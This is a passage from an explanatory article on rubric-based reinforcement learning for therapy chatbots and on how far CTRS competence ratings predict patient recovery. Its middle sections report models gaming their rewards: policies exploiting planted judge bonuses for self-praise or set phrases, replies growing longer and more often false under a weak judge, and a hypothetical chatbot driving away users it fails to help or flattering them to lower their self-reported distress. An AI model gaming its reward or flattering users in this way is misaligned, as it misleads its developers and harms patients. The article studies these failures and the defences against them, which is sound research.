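where w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the judge decides that the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. In the blood pressure example, suppose that seeing a provider is essential, the diagnosis is a pitfall, the symptoms and lifestyle advice are important, and tone is optional. The weights add up to 3.6. A reply that fails only on diagnosis now gets 2.7/3.6, or 0.75, while one that fails only on tone gets 0.92.

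The policy writes several replies to the same prompt, and the judge scores them all. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four replies score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the results are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. It applies a reply's result equally to every word in it, including words that had nothing to do with the score.

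When all the replies get the same reward, the algorithm learns nothing from them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* that, with a pass-or-fail reward, a policy that succeeds one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. A rubric gives partial credit, so a near miss can still earn a higher reward than a hopeless reply.

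Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using reference answers as a guide. They compared policies trained on these rubrics with a policy trained on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10. In the best rubric version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up scores for each criterion. This version scored up to 31% higher than the policy trained without rubrics on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

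The same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied both the training rewards and the HealthBench scores, so the policy may have partly learned what that judge tends to score highly. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have an answer key.

The quality of the rubric also mattered. A single list of generic criteria for every prompt did worse than criteria written for each prompt. In a separate test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, policies scored 35.9% with rubrics that a model wrote using a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics it wrote without one, and 34.8% with rubrics written by physicians.

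Developers can also learn the rubric from people's choices between pairs of replies. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes a rubric and a second uses it to predict which reply people preferred. The researchers train the two models in turns, rewarding each when the prediction is right. In one test, the question was whether a thumb war is violent. A rival judge chose a reply about armed conflict, while the learned rubric had a hard rule that the reply must address thumb wars.

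This method predicted preferences correctly 74.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for an earlier one that trained the two models separately. Training a policy on its judgments raised the policy's average score on tests of instruction-following and general quality from 46.8 to 55.4, while a policy trained with a rival reward model reached 52.3. But a rubric learned from preferences can pick up people's preference for flattery, as OpenAI's reward based on users' approval may have done.

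### A chatbot trained on the CTRS

In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using scores on the CTRS, a therapist competence scale, as the reward.

A second small model played the patients. Each patient had a profile based on CBT, with core beliefs, automatic thoughts and ways of coping. One patient was about to give up on building a website because he took every setback as proof that he was worthless. The researchers started with 106 profiles and used software to expand them to 13,093. Every conversation had five messages from each side, which the researchers considered roughly equivalent to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

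Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the judge. To find out which CTRS items it could reasonably score, two CBT-trained clinicians, both co-authors, first rated simulated conversations. Both rated 23 of these, and their agreement (alpha) was highest for pacing, at 0.72, and lowest for applying techniques (0.35) and guided discovery (0.23). The researchers dropped those two lowest items from the reward. On the other nine, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the clinicians' averaged 0.56.

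The judge also looked for four safety violations: giving advice about medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or a severe inability to function. The reward was

R = (sum of the nine item scores, each divided by 6) − 0.1 × (number of violations).

In this formula, a violation subtracts 0.1 from the reward and one extra point on a single item adds 0.17. But the paper elsewhere calls the reward an average, and it reports that a penalty of 0.2 often made the reward negative early in training, which fits an average much better than a sum. If the reward was an average, it took 5.4 extra points across the nine items to offset a violation. Either way, a model could offset the penalty for ignoring a crisis by showing more skill elsewhere.

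Training took 280 updates. In each update, the policy had four conversations with each of 16 patients, so the judge scored 17,920 conversations in all. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost at about $700, most of it for the judge.

The two clinicians then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after it, without knowing which were which. The average score rose from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers repeated the comparison with other raters and with two patient simulators that had not been used in training.

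| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, blinded | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| An outside clinician, blinded | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training judge | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| o3-mini as judge | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Consistent MI as patient, training judge | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| SimPatient as patient, training judge | 0.16 | 0.62 |

The improvement is therefore not specific to one judge or one simulator. On the original scale, the clinicians' average rating rose from 0.9 to 3.4 out of 6. Eleven items at that level would total about 38, just below the usual pass mark of 40.

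The starting score was low partly because nobody had told the model what the raters were looking for. Its instructions were only to act as a professional CBT therapist and to be colloquial and concise, and it almost never set an agenda. In one comparison, the researchers had an algorithm rewrite those instructions without changing the model, and the judge's average score rose from 0.23 to 0.49. The trained model averaged 0.59, so the model could already do much of what training taught it.

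In another comparison, training the model to imitate human therapists' replies in published transcripts lowered its score to 0.15. Imitation may have worked poorly for this small model, or the judge may rate textbook CBT higher than the way practising therapists talk.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether jargon or length could raise the judge's scores. They took 320 conversations and inserted CBT terms into two or three of the therapist's messages, which raised the average number of such terms from 1.9 to 6.4. The score fell from 0.232 to 0.228. Making the messages longer without adding jargon gave a score of 0.227. Neither of these simple changes raised the score, but a training algorithm can try thousands of variations and keep the ones that do.

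Scores on the two dropped items rose as well. With the new simulators, the score for guided discovery rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7. The model may have learned a more general skill, or the judge may have scored every item higher once the conversation looked like good CBT (a halo effect). The clinicians agreed so poorly on guided discovery that their ratings could hardly settle the question.

### What the safety penalty did

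The average rate of safety violations that clinicians found fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The average covers four kinds of violation, one of which, medication advice, never occurred. After training, the model still failed to address a crisis in about 20% of the conversations, down from 50%, and a severe inability to function in about 40%, down from 80%.

The judge's rate fell further, from 0.38 to 0.13. The judge had matched the clinicians before training but was more lenient afterwards, as one would expect if the policy had begun to exploit the judge's mistakes. The gap is only about six of the 80 yes-or-no marks, so it could easily be chance.

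When the researchers trained the model without the penalty, the judged violation rate was 0.43, slightly worse than before training. The model failed to address a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 10% with the penalty. The CTRS has no item for noticing danger, so a model can continue with a well-organised agenda after a client hints at suicide and lose few points. The penalty did not reduce skill, which the judge rated at 0.59 on average with it and 0.53 without.

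In the conversations that the clinicians had rated, the judge caught 21 of the 26 failures to address a crisis but also raised 31 false alarms. Huang and colleagues consider this acceptable for screening, because missing a real failure does more harm than a false alarm. When used as a reward, though, the judge sometimes penalised the policy for replies that the clinicians thought were safe.

No real patient took part in the training or the tests, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that the trained model would relieve anyone's symptoms. The simulated patients had automatic thoughts written into their profiles, so a model that asked about such thoughts was likely to find some. Real patients may not report them as readily.

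### Why the correlation may not survive training

Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.17 between competence and recovery among therapists who were trying to help their patients. A therapist who sets a clear agenda has probably also had good training and thought about the patient beforehand. If that preparation is what helps, the agenda predicts recovery without causing it. A policy rewarded for setting agendas will learn to set them but may not learn anything like the preparation.

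Part of the correlation may also come from patients who are easy to treat. That part doesn't help a policy improve when GRPO compares several conversations with the same simulated patient.

Even if the correlation between score and quality is entirely causal, selecting for a high score improves quality only slightly. Quality here means the benefit to patients. Suppose a developer generates many candidates, such as different versions of a therapy chatbot, and keeps the one with the highest score. If score and quality both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.17, a candidate that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected quality 0.17 × z standard deviations above average.

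| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.55 |

*Both columns show standard deviations above the average candidate.*

At a correlation of 0.17, the top scorer among 1,000 candidates has an outstanding score but is only about half a standard deviation better than average. A more accurate score would help more than adding candidates. If the correlation were 0.34, the top scorer among 16 would be 0.60 standard deviations better than average, ahead of the top scorer among 1,000 at 0.17. To gain one standard deviation at 0.17, the top scorer would have to score 5.9 standard deviations above average, which would take hundreds of millions of candidates.

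Researchers call this procedure best-of-N selection and also use it to test rewards. In *Rubric-ARROW*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the reply that each reward model chose from N candidates with the best one available. If the gap between the two widens as N grows, they treat that as a sign of overoptimisation.

The table assumes that errors in the score follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Errors can instead be heavy-tailed, with very large ones much more common. True quality five standard deviations above average occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. If errors of the same size occur once in 1,000, nearly every candidate with a score that high owes its score mostly to error. As the developer searches more candidates, the highest-scoring one is increasingly likely to be the one with the largest error, and its expected quality falls towards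 the average.

Exploitable criteria are worse still, because a policy can trigger the same scoring error repeatedly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Suppose one candidate in 200 uses a phrase to which the judge always gives full marks, whatever else the reply contains. The next table shows the winner's expected quality in two cases, one where the phrase is unrelated to quality and one where candidates that use it are half a standard deviation worse than average. When several candidates get full marks, the developer picks one at random.

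| Candidates | Chance that someone uses the phrase | Winner's quality, harmless phrase | Winner's quality, harmful phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.00 | −0.49 |

If a harmful phrase earns high scores, picking the top scorer from a few candidates improves quality, but picking it from many gives a worse result than choosing at random. Studies of human therapists would probably not reveal the problem. Power and colleagues' studies had 16 therapists on average, and there is a 92% chance that none of 16 would use a phrase this rare. Training does more harm than a single selection because each time the phrase earns a high score, the algorithm makes it more common.

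### Experiments with overoptimised rubrics

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in reward models in 2023. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), training a policy against such a model beyond a certain point lowered the policy's score from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for true quality. Researchers have since found a similar pattern with rubrics.

Wang and colleagues deliberately planted a flaw in the judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever a reply had a particular feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a set layout or self-praise. They tried four features on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a planted bonus raised its score to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

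The policy began exploiting a feature sooner if that feature was already more common in good replies. On the instruction dataset, it began exploiting favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful replies, after 116 training steps. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful replies, and the policy took 478 steps to exploit it. The pattern rests on only six cases, but it is plausible because training for real quality also makes the features that accompany good replies more common. In therapy, the scale items that are associated with skill in human therapists could therefore be the first that a policy learns to fake.

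Policies also exploit judges without a planted flaw. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored the model's replies to a separate set of questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Strictness could explain why the stronger judge's scores were lower, but not why they fell while the training judge's rose.

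Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from flaws in the rubric. They trained policies with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models check the results. At each checkpoint, they looked at the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met. The share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

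The weak and strong judges made similar mistakes, but the strong judge made about one-seventh as many. They gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required point. A rater using the CTRS could make the same mistakes, for example by treating any mention of homework as homework that follows from the session.

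Training with a stronger judge did not correct the rubric's flaws. When the three checkers compared medical replies using the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts, but when they compared overall quality without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

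About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Replies grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call the imbalance only a likely cause because they did not test whether changing it would help. Their judges of overall quality were all language models, so human readers might have been more forgiving of the longer replies.

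The CTS-Psy has the same imbalance, because raters cannot use it to mark a therapist down for an unnecessary technique.

### Defences and the evidence for them

A held-out judge, which scores the policy but never supplies its reward, can reveal that training has gone wrong, and did so in both Yang's and Mahmoud's experiments. But to find flaws in the rubric, it has to judge without the rubric. Every clinician and model that rated skill in TherapyGym's checks used the CTRS, so the checks are good evidence that the model improved on the CTRS but weak evidence that its conversations became better. Huang and colleagues could have asked clinicians, without giving them the CTRS, which of two conversations they would prefer a patient to have.

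A stronger training judge also helps. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. But Yang's stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so the researchers used it only for occasional checks.

Minimum scores would prevent a policy from trading safety for skill, but none of these experiments tested them. The closest evidence is TherapyGym's penalty, which worked well even though the policy could still offset it with higher skill. A strict minimum might stall training at the start. The clinicians found that, before training, the model failed to address a severe inability to function in 80% of conversations. If each failure reduced the reward to zero, and failures were independent, all four conversations with a patient would get zero 41% of the time, and they would give no training signal for GRPO.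 A developer could begin with a penalty and switch to a minimum once most conversations meet it. Larger penalties may also make training unstable, as Huang and colleagues report for penalties of 0.2 and 1.0.

Early stopping means ending training when quality peaks. Developers can't use the training judge's score to find that peak, because in Mahmoud's experiments the score was still at or near its highest point when training ended. With the weak judge, the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

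Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no panel of judges. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This measure correlated with the panel's scores (r = 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. But both signals depend on the rubric. With the strong judge, both peaked near the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

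Changing the rubric during training makes it harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly left out 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% when about half the criteria were left out, compared with 50.4% when none were. The score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when no criteria were left out. This method slows the exploitation of bad criteria, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

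Other researchers rewrite the criteria. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), policies trained on the original rubrics improved at first and then declined rapidly. When the researchers repeatedly revised the rubrics by comparing varied, very good replies, the decline came much later. This makes sense because a policy soon produces replies that all satisfy the old criteria, and only finer distinctions can separate them. *RubricArmor* recommends repairing rubrics before training starts. Similarly, when Bansal and colleagues trained a model to rewrite search queries, they checked their rubric against expert judgements they had held back, and combined its score with a direct measure of whether the search found the answer.

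Criteria added during training can have the same faults as the original ones. Xu and colleagues list results for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria in this way. It raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, where a model compares replies, from 33.5% to 55.0%. When corrected for reply length, however, the win rate fell from 36.2% to 30.4%, so much of the apparent improvement probably came from longer replies.

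## Checking highly rated systems by results

Some AI systems have recently begun to get higher marks than licensed therapists on the CTRS. In a comparison described in the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), 75 mental health professionals and trainees read two written CBT sessions, one by a chatbot and one by a human therapist, and scored the human higher. Ten months later, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result from a much larger experiment.

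### A chatbot that outscored six therapists

Limbic, a company that sells mental health AI, led the study and tested its own product, the Limbic Layer, which is software wrapped around an ordinary language model. According to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, the layer checks each message for emotions and signs of danger, guides the conversation through the stages of a CBT session, and revises the model's draft before the user sees it.

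The researchers randomly assigned 227 adults to a text session with a language model alone, the same model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two expert clinicians then scored the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted them. Models with the layer scored 43% higher on the CTRS than models without it, and also outscored the therapists. Of the sessions with the layer, 74.3% scored above the top tenth of human sessions.

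That last figure is less decisive than it sounds. Six therapists conducted 26 sessions in total, so the top tenth is two or three sessions. The therapists also had to type, without hearing or seeing the client. The blog post *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026) also reports the neuroscientist Michael Halassa's objection that the participants knew they were evaluating agents and were not genuinely seeking care.

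Participants rated the alliance with the AI about the same as the alliance with the therapists, but 26 human sessions are too few to show that the two are equal. If half of the other 201 sessions used the layer, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations.

The advantage over plain models is better established, because the same models were compared with and without the layer. But the layer leads every session from an agenda to a proper close, and an agenda and good pacing raise a session's CTRS score. Some of the gain is therefore to be expected, since the software was built to run the kind of session that scores well.

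Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people who used Limbic's app in ordinary life. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* gives a recovery rate of 51.7% for users with the highest exposure to the layer and 32.8% for those with less. According to the blog post, only about 800 users had their symptoms tracked.

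Nobody randomised how much of the layer each user received. The layer is most active in structured therapy sessions and least active in open conversation, so users who worked through the sessions received more of it. Those users may have been more motivated or already improving. Some users were also seeing a human therapist in the NHS, and the keenest app users may have engaged more with that therapy as well.

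Differences in motivation alone could produce almost exactly the recovery rates Limbic reported. Suppose, for illustration, that the layer has no effect, and that 60% of motivated users recover compared with 25% of other users. If motivated users make up 76% of the high-exposure group and 22% of the low-exposure group, the recovery rates will be 52% and 33%. The layer may well help people, but we can't tell that from Limbic's figures.

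### Full sessions and single replies

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University obtained a more modest result with their own chatbot. It held one 30-minute session with each of 65 university students who had mild or moderate distress, such as worry about presentations. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that the chatbot reached the pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, close to the 38.8 that Goldberg and colleagues' community therapists averaged after training.

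The researchers compared the chatbot with human therapists from earlier studies, who averaged 40.3. The result depended heavily on which studies they used. The chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations below the therapists in all 17 studies combined, about the same as those in the six best studies, and 0.5 above those in five studies of medium quality. The therapists in the remaining six studies must have received much higher marks. Some of them may have been excellent, but lenient raters would produce the same pattern. The chatbot's own raters were graduate students who knew they were scoring an AI.

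The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but worse at finding key beliefs, guiding discovery and fitting the strategy to the person.

Other researchers have compared single replies, and language models usually do very well in these comparisons. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, took therapists' replies from real sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, a relative of CBT, and had GPT-5.2 answer the same clients. Eleven psychotherapists rated the model's replies higher than the therapists' for understanding, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration and fit with the therapy. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists rated Gemini's answers above human therapists' on all six qualities they considered.

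Rating replies outside their sessions puts the human therapist at a disadvantage, because a reply like "Mm. And then?" may be exactly right during the session but look poor on paper beside a full paragraph.

Length probably affects ratings too. Quartz (2026) cites a 2023 study in which health professionals judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. ChatGPT's answers typically had 211 words and the physicians' 52. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), therapists and Llama 3.1 wrote replies of nearly equal length to five invented patients. The therapists spent a median of 18 minutes on each reply. When 54 clinicians rated the replies blind, the model averaged 4.00 out of 5 for overall quality and the therapists 3.96. Llama 3.1 is far weaker than current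 models, so length may not be the only reason its advantage was so small.

In optional comments, some clinicians wrote that the model's replies were generic, too empathetic and not challenging enough. None of the five rating questions covered whether a reply challenged the patient, so the lack of challenge did not directly affect the scores.

### Why a chatbot's score says less than a therapist's

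The correlation of 0.17 between competence and recovery comes from studies of human therapists, and it may be higher, lower or absent for chatbots. A system like Limbic's also scores above nearly all the therapists it was compared with, and researchers have few results from human therapists who score that high.

There was also little reason for a scale for human therapists to include faults that are rare in trained humans. Herbener suggests that chatbots may need entirely new assessments because of habits such as sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot could pass the CTRS. If it organised the session well and made the user feel understood, it could earn all 36 points on the six items for general skills. It would then need only 4 of the 30 points for cognitive therapy to reach the pass mark, even if it hardly ever questioned a harmful belief.

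Raters assume a good deal about human therapists without needing to check. A therapist who listens closely in one session will probably remember the patient next week and notice if they arrive drunk. But a chatbot that does well in one transcript may still lose track of earlier sessions, or handle an anxious student well and a psychotic user badly.

A few recordings give only a rough idea of a therapist's average score, whereas a developer can rate thousands of a chatbot's sessions and measure its average very precisely. But the score's meaning for patients remains uncertain. Schuster, Plessen and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *AI Agents Are Coming* that an AI could deliver therapy with high fidelity and still not be fully effective.

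### Watching the symptoms during treatment

Clinics can find out how patients are doing without rating any sessions. In routine outcome monitoring, patients fill in a short symptom questionnaire before each session. Software compares the score with an expected course, which researchers calculate from large numbers of earlier patients who started at a similar level. If the patient is doing much worse than expected, the software warns the therapist. Suppose patients who start at 80 usually score about 70 by the fourth session, and nine in ten score below 85. A patient who scores 90 at that session will trigger a warning, however well the sessions seem to be going.

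Therapists need the warning because they rarely predict which clients will get worse. In 2005, Corinna Hannan and colleagues asked therapists to predict which of 550 clients would finish treatment worse than they began. The therapists knew that about 8% of clients typically do. They named three clients and were right about one, but 40 got worse. A statistical rule based on the questionnaires identified most of the 40, though it also raised false alarms.

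These therapists had been in the room for every session, so a rater who hears one recording is unlikely to do better. The result is also a reason to distrust a chatbot's own account of how its users are doing.

Monitoring helps patients a little. In 2021, Kim de Jong and colleagues pooled 58 studies with more than 21,000 patients and found that symptoms improved by an extra 0.15 standard deviations when therapists received feedback on patients' progress. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 56% of monitored patients would do better than the typical unmonitored patient. Fewer patients also dropped out with feedback. By the pooled estimate, a dropout rate of 20% would fall to about 17%.

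The benefit is probably small because the therapist learns from a warning that something is wrong but not what to do about it. A chatbot could ask the same questions every week at almost no cost, but someone would still have to decide what happens after a warning, such as whether a clinician takes over or at least reads the recent conversations.

### Trials that measured symptoms

Randomised trials can show whether chatbots reduce symptoms, whatever raters think of their conversations. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced the first such trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, reports that the researchers assigned 106 adults to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. The participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder.

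Depressed Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% from their starting point, but people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. After eight weeks, the Therabot group's depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points and the waiting group's by 4.2. The difference of 3.7 points is a large effect for a chatbot, but it shows only that Therabot was better than waiting. Some of the difference may have come from having any daily activity that felt like treatment.

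In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made a tougher comparison by randomly assigning 185 adults to a chatbot designed for solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to questionnaires alone. Both chatbots reduced depression more than questionnaires did, and neither had a significant effect on anxiety or well-being. The therapy chatbot did slightly, but not significantly, better than ChatGPT. With about 60 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than half a standard deviation. In Limbic's experiment, by contrast, adding a therapeutic design to general models raised their ratings by 43%. It is still unknown whether a gain like that improves users' symptoms.

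Per Carlbring and colleagues in Stockholm compared an AI with therapists. According to Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026), 263 adults with social anxiety joined a trial of a nine-week online course based on a self-help book. Four of the six groups received weekly written feedback on their homework, from either an AI or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who was writing and deceived the other half, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of people's expectations.

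Social anxiety scores fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with therapists' feedback, although three in four participants had expected more from a human. Neither the real nor the supposed author of the feedback made a measurable difference. Some people who received AI feedback replied that nobody had ever understood them so well.

ISRCTN's *PSY-CHAI*, the trial's registration, describes it as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the AI was no worse than therapists by more than a set margin. The groups were small for that purpose. If about 88 people received each kind of feedback and their scores had a standard deviation of 12, the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the therapists could plausibly have been five points better. All these participants also followed the same course, which may have produced most of the benefit. A psychologist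 read every AI message before it was sent, so the trial did not test an AI working alone, although none of the messages needed changing.

Pooled results are less encouraging for anxiety than for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies of depression, though the results varied considerably. Across eight studies of anxiety the average was 0.03, with a confidence interval that excludes an average benefit above 0.15. The Stockholm result does not necessarily conflict with this, because the AI in that study supported an established treatment for one anxiety disorder.

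*AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a longer trial, in which access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. People who have access to a chatbot may hardly use it, so the trial is evidence about the effect of offering one more than the effect of using one. Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026) describes a review that found a modest reduction in depressive symptoms but judged the trials too weak to show whether the AI itself was responsible.

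These trials give fair evidence that chatbots can relieve depression for some weeks, compared with little or no help. None of them tested whether the chatbots rated most competent relieve it most.

### What outcomes cost as a signal

Training directly on results instead of ratings is impractical because results take too long to arrive. Huang and colleagues updated their therapy chatbot 280 times using CTRS scores. If they had waited ten weeks before each update to see how users' symptoms changed, training would have taken about 54 years. The final questionnaire would also have given them only one number for ten weeks of conversation, without showing which messages had helped.

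Outcomes are also noisy. A user's depression may lift because of a new job or return after a bereavement, and the algorithm would attribute either change to the chatbot. Random assignment evens out such events between large groups, but it doesn't remove their effect on one user's outcome.

Missing answers are a more serious problem because they can bias the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 users recover. If 90% of the recovered users and half of the others fill in the final questionnaire, 36 of the 66 answers will come from recovered users, and the recovery rate will appear to be 55%. If the chatbot annoys the users it fails to help, so that only a quarter of them answer, the apparent rate rises to 71%. A chatbot trained to raise this figure could learn to drive those users away. Developers can prevent that by counting everyone who started and treating missing answers as failures, though this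 penalises the chatbot for users who recovered and lost interest.

Most outcome measures are also self-reports, and a chatbot that tells users every day how much progress they are making might lower their reported distress more than their actual distress. The risk is greatest if the chatbot asks the questions itself, because it can choose when to ask and what to say beforehand. A separate person or program should collect the answers, ideally along with measures the chatbot can't easily influence, such as days off work.

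People under pressure to meet a target can distort outcomes too. NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for depression and anxiety, has long had a target for half its patients to recover. To count as recovered, patients must start above a cut-off on at least one of two questionnaires and finish below it on both. On the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, the cut-off is 10. A patient who goes from 10 to 9 can therefore count as recovered, while one who goes from 24 to 12 does not, despite improving far more. A service that cared only about the target would prefer mildly ill patients and end treatment when they happened to score well. Training an AI system to meet such a target would produce similar shortcuts without anyone intending it. The NHS's measure of "reliable recovery" removes the most trivial cases by also requiring a minimum improvement.

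Even an accurate symptom score leaves out part of what people want from therapy. MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* argues that people also want to understand themselves, make different choices and improve their relationships, and that these gains take time. A user could become less anxious by avoiding everyone who makes them anxious, and a four-week questionnaire might record this as success.

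### How many patients a check needs

Researchers can estimate in advance how many patients they need to detect a given correlation. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, the number is

n = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

For r = 0.17, z is 0.172, which gives the earlier figure of about 270 patients. With ten patients per therapist and a therapist effect of 5%, the number needed rises to about 390. If 19% of patients go missing, as in Oslo, researchers need to recruit about 480, more than five times the average size of the studies that Power and colleagues pooled.

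For this calculation, a chatbot counts as one therapist, however many people use it. Correlating its session scores with users' recovery would again make the chatbot look skilful when its users were easy to treat. A fairer test would randomly assign users to a version that scores high on the CTRS or to a low-scoring one, and compare their symptoms some months later. The table shows how many users such a test would need for the same 80% chance of detecting a difference. The last column assumes that symptoms are tracked for about 9% of users, as they were for Limbic's.

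| True difference between versions, in standard deviations | Completed questionnaires | Users to enrol if 80% answer | Users to enrol if 9% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (equivalent to r = 0.17) | 260 | 330 | 2,900 |
| 0.15 (the benefit of monitoring) | 1,400 | 1,750 | 15,600 |
| 0.05 | 12,600 | 15,750 | 140,000 |

A clinic could not recruit 15,000 patients for one comparison, but a company with a popular chatbot could do it in days. It would need users' consent and a rule for moving people to human care if they got worse. It would also have to follow up users who stop answering, because a large sample doesn't correct the bias caused by their missing answers.

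Most trials would still miss rare harms. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, a trial with 100 users has a 90% chance of including no such case, and a trial would need about 3,000 users to have a 95% chance of including one. A rater, however, can recognise a dangerous reply in a test conversation before anyone has acted on it.

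## Carrying the lessons to other open-ended AI work

Besides therapy, developers train models for other tasks without an answer key, such as planning research, giving advice, drawing up strategies and writing stories. The clinical evidence would be a warning to all of them if the following argument were sound:

1. In open-ended work, experts' ratings of how someone worked are the best signal developers can get in time for training.
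2. In therapy, such ratings predict results only weakly.
3. The causes of that weakness also operate in other open-ended work.
4. Such ratings are therefore weak training targets in all of it.

AI research is a good test of this argument because researchers have recently given AI systems whole research projects and checked both what the systems wrote and what they achieved.

### Where better signals exist

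In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith considers whether AI systems could take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. For some research, they only need to see whether a number improves, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In the experimental sciences, they must also ask whether an experiment was worth running and what its result means, but experts have a fairly strong record of settling such questions. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or overall strategies for AI safety, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to persist.

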